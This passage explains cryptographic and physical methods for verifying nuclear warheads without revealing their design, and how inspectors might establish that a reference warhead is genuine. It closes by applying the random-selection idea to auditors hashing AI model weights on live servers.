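The host might try to make the fake pass by preparing its detector with 3,000 bubbles. To prevent this, the inspectors have the host prepare two sets of detectors, then choose at random which set goes behind which object. If the false set goes behind the reference warhead, the total there is only 4,500, which exposes the cheating. A cheating host therefore has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a one in 1,000 chance over ten rounds.

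For the inspectors to learn nothing, the objects must match and the host must prepare the detectors correctly. If the host places a real warhead slightly off-centre, the picture will show differences and may reveal part of the design. The host therefore has its own reason to follow the protocol carefully.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated the method in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads. The detectors produced a uniform picture when two arrangements matched and revealed the differences when they didn't.

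In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed another method, which is more sensitive to the exact isotopes (forms of each element) in a warhead. High-energy light is sent through the warhead onto a foil whose composition only the host knows, and inspectors measure the light that the foil gives off. Because this light depends on both the warhead and the foil, the inspectors can't work out the design from it, but they can compare the result with that of the reference warhead. In 2018, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian reported that an experiment with harmless mock-ups had distinguished real designs from fakes.

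### How do inspectors know that the reference warhead is real?

These comparisons show only that two objects match. If the host supplies a fake as the reference and identical fakes for inspection, the fakes will pass every test. The reference warhead is a trust anchor, so the inspectors have to establish that it is real by some other means.

One option is to measure a few general properties behind an information barrier, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. This makes a fake more expensive, but a host with spare plutonium could still build one that passes.

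A better option is to choose the reference warhead at random from missiles on active duty. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to put fake warheads on many of them in case an inspector comes. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, let inspectors choose a deployed missile and count its covered warheads. To use one as a reference, inspectors would also have to seal it and watch it until it is measured, or the host could swap it on the way.

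An auditor could choose reference weights in a similar way, by picking a server at random from those answering paying customers and having its weights hashed on the spot, instead of accepting a file from the developer. The developer depends on those servers for its income, so filling them with a weaker model just to deceive an auditor would be costly. But a developer can replace the weights within minutes, much faster than a state can exchange its warheads, so the auditor would have to pick servers without warning and repeat the check for as long as the audit's conclusions remain in use.
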